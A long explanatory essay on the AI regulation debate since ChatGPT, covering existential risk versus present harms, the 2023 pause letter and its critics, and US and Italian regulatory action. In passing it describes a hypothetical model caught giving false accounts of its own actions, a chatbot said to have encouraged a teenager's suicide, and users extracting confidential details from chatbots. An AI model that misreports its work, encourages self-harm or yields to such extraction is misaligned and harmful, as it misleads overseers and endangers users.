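# Existential risk and present harms in the debate over AI regulation since ChatGPT

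## Who takes part in the debate and what they mean by AI harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that governments apply to AI systems and to the organisations that build or use them. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was mainly a subject for specialists. Since then legislatures and heads of government have taken it up, and they have received conflicting advice about what the danger is. Some advisers want governments to prevent future AI systems from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Others want them to stop harms that AI systems already cause, such as discriminatory hiring and wrongful arrests. A third view, strongest among technology investors, is that heavy regulation would do more damage than the technology.

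Four groups give most of the advice on AI regulation: AI companies and their investors, advocates worried about existential risk, civil-society groups, and government agencies, which also regulate it. Their debate runs from an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause, to the bills before the US Congress in December 2026. They disagree about facts, such as how likely a machine that nobody can control is, and about values. Some of the disagreement is also about words, because they use several of the main terms in different senses.

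### Existential risk, present harms and longtermism

The usual definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction and also any future in which people survive but can never recover their freedom or prospects. The definition leaves out many terrible outcomes, such as a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, which Bostrom classed as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

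Legislators seldom write about extinction. Most laws on severe future harm use the term "catastrophic risk" to mean mass death or very large damage short of extinction.

Present harms are those that AI has already caused, including discrimination, fraud, surveillance, labour exploitation and injury to children. People often call these "near-term" and existential risks "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, explain why both labels mislead: bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade. They also note that researchers who study present harms often use "existential" for anything that threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Bostrom's grid classes such dangers as local and terminal, but he reserved "existential" for terminal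 dangers that are global.

Many existential-risk advocates hold an ethical view called longtermism, and critics often treat longtermism and concern about existential risk as the same thing. In *'Longtermism'* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill defined it as the view that changing the distant future for the better is "a key moral priority" today. Strong longtermism holds that this is the key moral priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* gives three premises for the view: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and people can act now to make their future better or worse. Given those premises, a small cut in the probability of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people now alive. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk* turned this reasoning into a rule for utilitarians called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable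 outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager: if an outcome is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero settles the argument. The comparison is a strong objection to someone who thinks human extinction from AI is very improbable but still wants to put it first. It is much weaker against someone who thinks extinction is likely, because that person needs only to want people alive today to survive and doesn't have to rely on a premise about future generations.

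### Both sides before ChatGPT

Worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good described machines that would design ever better machines. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed it among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He ranked these roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, below misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, somebody asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person in the process of turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculator.

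In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, presented a much milder version to the wider field in an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Jesse Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on 11 January. The signatories asked for research on making AI systems do what people want. They did not mention extinction or ask for regulation. The attached research agenda covered driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs, as well as loss of control over superintelligent machines.

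That mildness probably helps to explain why the signatories included both existential-risk advocates and people in the AI industry, two groups that developed in close contact. Bostrom signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Other signatories included the three founders of the laboratory DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, who soon afterwards co-founded OpenAI; Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia; and Yann LeCun, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk.

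Research on present harms started instead from what deployed systems did to particular people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that language models string words together by probability without understanding them, absorb the prejudices of the web text they learn from, and cause environmental harm that falls on the people who benefit least. Gebru had by then left Google in a dispute over the paper. She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

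By October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, this work had reached the White House. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, announced five protections to which everybody in America should have a claim:

- safe and effective systems
- protection against discrimination by algorithms
- control over one's own data
- notice that an automated system is in use, with an explanation
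- a human alternative, with somebody who can put mistakes right

They named victims, including fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and Black patients who lost the chance of a kidney transplant because software underestimated the severity of their disease. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) cited two more cases from the Blueprint. A hospital model for predicting sepsis gave so many false warnings that staff suffered "alert fatigue", and a hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The Blueprint had no legal force, and its drafters left it to policymakers to turn the protections into law.

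### Four groups and their frames

When these authors picked out certain victims and causes, they were doing what communication scholars call framing. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines this as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 would die, 22% chose it. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, a caution that applies to much writing about AI narratives.

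The table below uses his scheme to compare the groups. It shows typical positions, and some members of every group would reject the one given for their group.

| Group and examples | Typical harm | Victim | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and investors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz) | Benefits lost or delayed; a rival country in the lead; criminal misuse | Patients, customers, the national economy | Heavy or inconsistent regulation; malicious users | Voluntary commitments, light national rules, faster building |
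| Existential-risk advocates (Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, MIRI) | Loss of control over AI more capable than people | Everybody, including future generations | Competition between laboratories and between states | Tests before release, limits on training, an international halt |
| Civil-society groups (AI Now, DAIR, Public Citizen) | Discrimination, surveillance, fraud, exploitation | Workers, minorities, children, consumers | Companies that build and deploy the systems | Audits, a right of appeal, liability, bans on some uses |
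| Government agencies (US Federal Trade Commission, UK AI Security Institute) | Breach of existing law; threats to national security | Consumers, citizens, the state | Firms that break the law; hostile actors | Enforcement, guidance, testing, standards |

The groups also mostly describe each other as obstacles. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, warned in 2023 that the rules existential-risk advocates wanted could create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. This is a form of the regulatory capture argument, that regulation comes to serve the companies it ought to restrain. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023) compared Andreessen's position with that of Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry who also distrusted the existential-risk advocates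 but shared almost none of his conclusions. Many civil-society groups make the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention and action away from present harms.

The participants also have unequal means of influence. Only agencies can compel anyone to act, and only within the powers a legislature has given them. Existential-risk advocates have recently spent money on publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

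### Rules about size and rules about use

Lawmakers have to specify which systems a law covers, and different views of AI harm lead to different answers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate the figure in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second perform 10^19 a second together, and reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Officials can therefore identify the covered models before anyone uses them, which is what people want if they worry that the first accident could be one from which there is no recovery.

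A use-based rule applies to an AI system because of what it is used for, such as hiring or lending, regardless of its size. Most of the European Union's AI Act works this way, with the strictest duties on uses that legislators have classed as high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants can fall under such a rule even if it runs on a laptop and took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev criticise both designs in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). They argue that a compute threshold treats scale as a measure of danger and leaves out harms to labour and the economy, along with many problems that appear only after release. They also object to fixed categories of use because a system classed as low-risk can still hurt people in a setting that nobody foresaw.

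### One chatbot, four descriptions

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot with slightly more than 10^26 operations. Students write essays with it, an employer asks it to rank job applicants, programmers let it run code unattended, and teenagers talk to it at night.

The company's investors would point first to the essays and code the chatbot produces. They would argue that people freely choose the product and benefit from it, so each month of delay deprives them of that benefit and may let a Chinese rival take the market. If a swindler misused the chatbot, they would blame the swindler. They would accept filters, terms of service and perhaps one set of national rules.

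An existential-risk advocate considers the essays irrelevant and is alarmed that programmers already let the chatbot act unattended, although its developers cannot fully explain its behaviour, and that the developers are training a stronger successor. If testers catch the current model giving false accounts of its own actions in small matters, the advocate treats this as evidence that a later model might do the same in large ones. In the advocate's view, everyone is a potential victim, and the cause is a race that no laboratory feels able to leave. The remedy is a test that the successor must pass before release, or a legal power to stop its training.

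A civil-society group would begin with the employer and the teenagers. It would ask whether the chatbot marks down women's CVs as the earlier hiring tool did, and whether a rejected applicant can find out and appeal. On the risk to teenagers, it could cite the case of Adam Raine, who took his own life at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, testified about him before the US Congress in September 2025. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a chatbot had encouraged him to do so. The group would blame the company for releasing a product without enough care for its users, and would call for outside audits, protection for minors and liability.

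An agency can act on the chatbot harms that fall within its mandate but has little to offer on the rest. An employment regulator considers whether a chatbot used to select workers discriminates unlawfully. A consumer regulator considers whether a chatbot's advertising is false, and a security institute tests whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

All four descriptions could be accurate at once, but they lead to rules that apply to different cases. A compute threshold would cover this chatbot but not a smaller one that an employer uses to rank applicants. A rule on hiring would cover employers who use either chatbot but would not help the teenagers.

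### Three manifestos compared

In an August 2025 study, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three camps more systematically, using one text for each: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for existential-risk advocates, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for critical scholars of AI. They examined each text's vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how far it leaves people able to change course.

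MIRI expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities, who may also refuse it. In MIRI's account everybody loses, even those who briefly control the machine. Andreessen sees entrepreneurs as heroes and regulators and sceptics as obstacles, while DAIR wants researchers to share authorship with the communities they study and pay participants for their labour. MIRI treats science as a process that may escape human control, Andreessen as the source of all lasting growth, and DAIR as a political activity. Only DAIR treats a decision not to build as a general principle that communities may invoke against any harmful system.

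In the fourth comparison, which produced the paper's main finding, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text presents the future as fixed unless its own remedy prevails, whether that is a global off-switch, free markets or grassroots resistance. They call this determinism and think it narrows the choices that governments consider. They want policymakers to learn from the observed effects of AI, run small trials, and give injured people better ways to complain and obtain redress. They also address the objection that a catastrophe may not be observable until it is too late. They reply that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island while also modelling rare disasters, but they admit that the analogy may not hold if AI allows no second chance.

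"Determinism" seems too strong a word for much of what the paper describes. People who propose a policy usually warn that things will go badly without it, and a conditional warning is not fatalism. The paper also seems inconsistent about the critical scholars, since it describes them both as suggesting that governance is futile and as favouring regulation that informed the EU's AI Act.

A larger difficulty is that the study uses only one text per group. MIRI is more extreme than most of its camp. Andreessen is an investor, so no company that builds frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) is represented. DAIR's text is about how to do research, not how to regulate AI. None of the three texts comes from a government. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot and say they have not shown how such ideas reach policymakers. Their study is good evidence of how far apart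 three influential texts are, but only weak evidence about the groups behind them.

### Where the labels fail

Bristow and colleagues object more generally that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are stereotypes, which overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people, including open-source developers, security professionals and most of the world outside the rich countries. They do find real differences between the two sides. The deepest is probably over the chance that somebody will build autonomous systems beyond all control, which one side expects eventually and the other thinks negligible for the foreseeable future. They also differ in values, since one side tends to count the interests of the greatest number, including future people, while the other gives priority to those who are worst off now. But both distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, and they support many of the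 same policies.

The labels fail most clearly for the companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), an estimate more typical of an existential-risk advocate than of Andreessen. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Their sincerity does not remove the suspicion of self-interest, because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful and attracts investment whatever the speaker believes.

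Some people and groups associated with existential risk have also taken up present harms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas signed the 2015 letter and later, as a Google vice president, co-wrote the article by Richards and colleagues, which puts surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions ahead of extinction. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in proposing three US policies against both present and future harms. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told Transformer that its movement has one "bucket" for acute harms, such as those to children, and another for existential threats.

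Agencies often change how they describe AI harm when the government changes, and sometimes under the same government. The Biden White House published the Blueprint in 2022 and adopted a compute threshold a year later. In January 2025, President Trump's order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" presented AI as a race that regulation might slow. By March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump was accepting some rules on child safety and electricity costs. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how the fear of losing control of AI then conflicted with the fear of losing to China in June and July, with many leading figures trying to believe both.

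Some participants belong to none of the four groups. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun spoke of "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gather power and who mostly protest against data centres. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, the nationalist former Trump adviser, and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

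Researchers are still largely divided between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. As a rough comparison, *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers over the same years, and if collaborations formed at random between two fields of those relative sizes, about 55% would stay within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that the fields also use different vocabularies, with catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks on the safety side and fairness, labour and the environment more prominent on the ethics side.

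The two fields also collect different evidence. *Whose Safety?* reports that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated measurements of models, against 68.5% of ethics papers, and that only about 1% of safety papers study people. Safety researchers who appear before a legislature therefore tend to bring test results for a model, while ethics researchers are more likely to bring someone a system has hurt.

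## The 2023 pause letter and the reply from AI ethics researchers

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute had asked only for research in its 2015 letter, but this time the signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

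The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI nonprofits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The best known was Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk did not help draft the letter.

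### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of products already on sale could continue.

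The signatories asked four questions about the dangers: whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs (including the fulfilling ones), develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and job losses were already familiar worries in 2023, while the last two questions concern existential risk. The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "discrimination".

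Besides the moratorium, the signatories proposed a long list of measures for developers and policymakers to work on together:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real media from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on safety
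- institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption

Most of these proposals would apply to hiring software as well as to a frontier model, but readers can easily miss this because the letter is about "giant" experiments.

The central request was vague. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This was an early version of the compute thresholds that governments later adopted. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so nobody outside the company could have known exactly where the threshold lay.

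### The date and the number of signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public first saw it about a week later. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* reported over 1,100 signatures by the night of Tuesday 28 March, while Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* says the letter was published on Wednesday 29 March. The institute explained that somebody shared the embargoed text on social media too early. The version it circulated privately was probably dated 22 March, and the letter probably leaked on the 28th, shortly before the planned release.

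The signature counts vary much more. Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. A week later, *Open Letter Signed By Elon Musk Asks for 6-Month AI Pause* (Shteriova, 2023) reported that the Future of Life Institute's website displayed about 4,500 names beside a note that it had collected over 50,000. The institute's PDF of 5 May gives 27,565, and by August 2026 the institute was showing 31,810. Most likely, 50,000 people filled in the form and the lower figures cover only names the staff had checked. They had good reason to check, because pranksters had added people who never signed. "More than 30,000" is therefore the safer figure.

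### The reply of 31 March

The letter's first footnote lists research in support of the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* comes first, though only because the list is alphabetical. Its authors objected publicly. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the signatories had buried some good recommendations under "fearmongering and AI hype" and had addressed none of three ongoing harms:

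1. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, for products that profit a handful of firms.
2. Synthetic media are multiplying, which reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information.
3. Power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

Gebru and colleagues were right that the letter ignores the workers who label training data and the artists whose pictures go into it. They overstated their other two criticisms, about synthetic media and the concentration of power, since the signatories asked about propaganda, proposed watermarks, and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that Gebru and colleagues quote with approval. But the letter mentions nobody whom AI has already hurt. Gebru and colleagues name several such groups, including immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised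 by filtering the output of chatbots, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They wanted these people to have a say in the rules.

They argued mainly that accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wrote that calling a language model a "digital mind" exaggerates what it can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. People then trust its output too readily and blame the machine for its makers' choices.

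This argument is persuasive as a point about law, because no court can fine a language model. It is less effective against the fear of losing control, because an engineer can be fully answerable for a reactor and still have reason to worry that it will do something she did not intend. The signatories also blamed builders, describing laboratories in an "out-of-control race" and asking for liability. Changing the words used for the system does not settle the underlying disagreement, which was about whether anyone would soon build a system that its makers could not stop.

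Gebru and colleagues also disliked the signatories' hope that a pause would give society "a chance to adapt". They thought this treated ever larger models as inevitable and only the pace of development as a choice, whereas companies were deciding to build them for profit and regulation could change those decisions. That is a fair reading of "adapt", but the signatories had also written that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Enforcing that condition would do much more than slow the companies down.

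Gebru and colleagues wanted rules that were mostly about transparency. They argued that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also wanted companies to be responsible for making their tools safe and accountable for what those tools produce, and governments to prevent exploitative labour practices.

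Much of this matches the letter. Both groups wanted watermarks or similar labels, developers held responsible for harm, and outsiders able to examine the systems through audits or disclosure. A legislator could have drafted a reasonable bill from these shared proposals alone. It would have left out the letter's pause, tracking of computing power and funding for technical safety research, as well as the reply's protections for workers.

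### Kapoor and Narayanan's objections

On 29 March, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had published a more detailed criticism in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, titled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought the signatories had picked a speculative version of each risk and ignored the version already hurting people.

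| Risk | Version they attributed to the letter | Version they considered real | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Propagandists flood the media with machine-written lies | People rely on output that is plausible but false | The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool |
| Labour | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies gain power over workers and artists | Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
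| Safety | Humanity loses control of civilisation | Attackers exploit chatbots connected to other software | Users had extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot released so far |

On propaganda, they said that distributing lies is harder than writing them, and that they knew of no prominent disinformation campaign using the open models that had been available for some time. On jobs, they thought GPT-4's scores in exams designed for people were weak evidence of its usefulness at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and so helps to advertise it. They also warned that fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy, as it had when OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4.

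Kapoor and Narayanan objected to the pause itself on practical grounds. The signatories had compared AI with human cloning and other technologies that society had halted. The two replied that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons or cloning, that the cost was falling fast and that the know-how was already widespread. A compressed version of LLaMA, a model from Meta, took up four gigabytes and ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted governments to rely on product safety and consumer protection, with different measures for search engines, personal assistants and medical software.

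This is a good argument against trying to contain models that people can already download. It is weaker against a halt to training larger models, which only a few companies could train in 2023, as the institute pointed out. If costs keep falling, more companies will be able to train them, so a pause might delay larger models but could not prevent them permanently.

Other critics focused on the distraction argument. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". An article in The Conversation pointed to Canada, where artists and civil-liberties organisations had written two letters about AI that received much less attention. It also accused the Canadian government of using long-term fears to rush its AI bill through without consulting the people affected. The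 Canadian case is more concrete than most versions of the argument, but it does not show that the two letters would have received more attention without the pause letter, since few campaigns can get as much coverage as one that Musk has signed.

### What the defenders answered

The Future of Life Institute replied on 31 March that discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and concentrated economic power were also "deeply concerning", and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". It cited its support for the EU's AI Act and for the US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it admitted that it might be wrong to expect machines that match people at almost any task, but said the implications would be profound if it was right.

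The reply shows that the institute considered present harms important. It only partly answers the distraction argument, because the institute's critics were talking about the limited attention of journalists and legislators, and two problems that both deserve action can still compete for that attention. The institute had also left discrimination out of the letter and put it in an explanatory page that far fewer people saw.

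Tegmark had a weaker answer for the researchers who objected to being cited. He told Reuters that by citing someone, the institute claimed only that the person endorsed that particular sentence. But the sentence begins by referring to AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", an idea that Gebru and her colleagues rejected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute also cited, said AI did not have to reach human level to worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood by the letter and argued that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

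Bengio defended the letter more carefully in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. Gebru and colleagues had attributed the letter to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Bengio wrote that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written, and that nobody should set aside harm to people alive today, because it is more tangible than distant risks. He proposed weighing every risk by its size and probability. He thought the greatest danger in the next few years would come from people who misused AI or did not understand the consequences of using it. He called the hope that companies would slow down "slim", but thought a public discussion was worth starting.

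BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio, major tech leaders call for six-month pause* describes a press conference where Tegmark also argued that, because of competition, no company could stop alone, so each would want all of them to pause at once. He, Bengio and Emilia Javorsky of the institute agreed that six months might not be enough to create the necessary rules.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, found the signatories hard to understand as a group. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and how people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive could now call it dangerous. He disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder, who wanted a complete shutdown, but thought that position at least consistent. One signatory, a friend who had long been sceptical about AI catastrophe, gave him a more ordinary reason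 for signing: researchers had begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had made their work obsolete within months.

### What early signatories believed

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), put such questions to more of the signatories for *Why They're Worried*. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, while the rest filled in a form.

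Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the names at the top could win public attention. Some wanted to push regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped to give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

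Their worries overlapped heavily with the harms that Gebru and colleagues accused the signatories of ignoring. Most mentioned job losses. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in poor countries, and several others feared that a few companies would become more powerful than most states. But a few put existential risk first. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity.

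Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for an undergraduate course and acknowledge its "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About a quarter of the people they emailed chose to take part, so the sample was self-selected, and MIT is over-represented. The institute had personally approached many of the early signatories, who may therefore differ from the thousands who joined after the publicity. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, which may have encouraged some interviewees to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages.

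So the study cannot show what share of the 30,000 signatories feared extinction, but even in an unrepresentative sample, a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove the idea that they all did. Supporters of a pause cannot assume that everyone who signed wanted one, nor can critics assume that every signatory was a longtermist. Gebru and colleagues partly avoided the critics' mistake by calling the institute longtermist and saying they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had joined it.

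### No pause, but a different discussion

No major laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had intensified. After a year, its executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had conceded the dangers but "if anything they have sped up".

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists more action by governments, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. It is uncertain how much of this the letter caused, since the EU and Canada were already discussing bills, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have attracted legislators' attention anyway. The letter's effect on public discussion is easier to see. Canada's innovation minister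 responded within days, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, used the letter to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. Officials and prominent scientists became able to discuss loss of control in public, and in May 2023 many of them signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

Some signatories thought they had achieved little beyond talk. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, complained in September 2023 that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data or to enough openness about its models' architecture. Gebru and colleagues had asked for both kinds of openness in their reply to the letter he signed.

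The idea of slowing AI development later gained support within AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

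## Regulators that applied existing law to AI

On 25 April 2023, four weeks after the pause letter appeared, the heads of four US agencies announced that they already had legal powers over AI and meant to use them. They did so in a three-page *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. The four were Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

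The regulators preferred the term "automated systems" to AI and defined it broadly, as software and algorithmic processes that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions. A simple scoring program that ranks prospective tenants would qualify. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas this definition applies regardless of a system's power.

The four officials were most concerned about unlawful discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and none of them mentioned losing control of AI. Chopra and colleagues traced discrimination to training data that are unrepresentative or record past prejudice, to models so opaque that even their developers may not know whether they are fair, and to developers who misunderstand where customers will use their products. In the press release from the CFPB (2023), Khan also warned of fraud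 and gave the best-known summary of the agencies' position: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

Each agency had already acted before the joint statement. The CFPB had told lenders that they must explain why they deny someone credit, even if they use a complex model. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening algorithms, and the EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The joint statement created no rights or duties, according to a note at its end. It was a promise by four officials about how they would use their powers, and their successors were free to drop it.

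### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later, just after the pause letter became public, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there. According to the press release reproduced in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the authority objected that OpenAI collected personal data unlawfully, didn't inform people about it and had no system for checking children's ages.

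In April the authority set out what OpenAI had to do before the service could return. The conditions in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* included:

- a clear notice about how ChatGPT uses personal data
- a proper legal basis for training on users' data, which had to be consent or "legitimate interest"
- ways for people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, to correct or erase false statements about themselves and to object to the use of their data
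- an immediate question about age at sign-up, and by the end of September a system to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent

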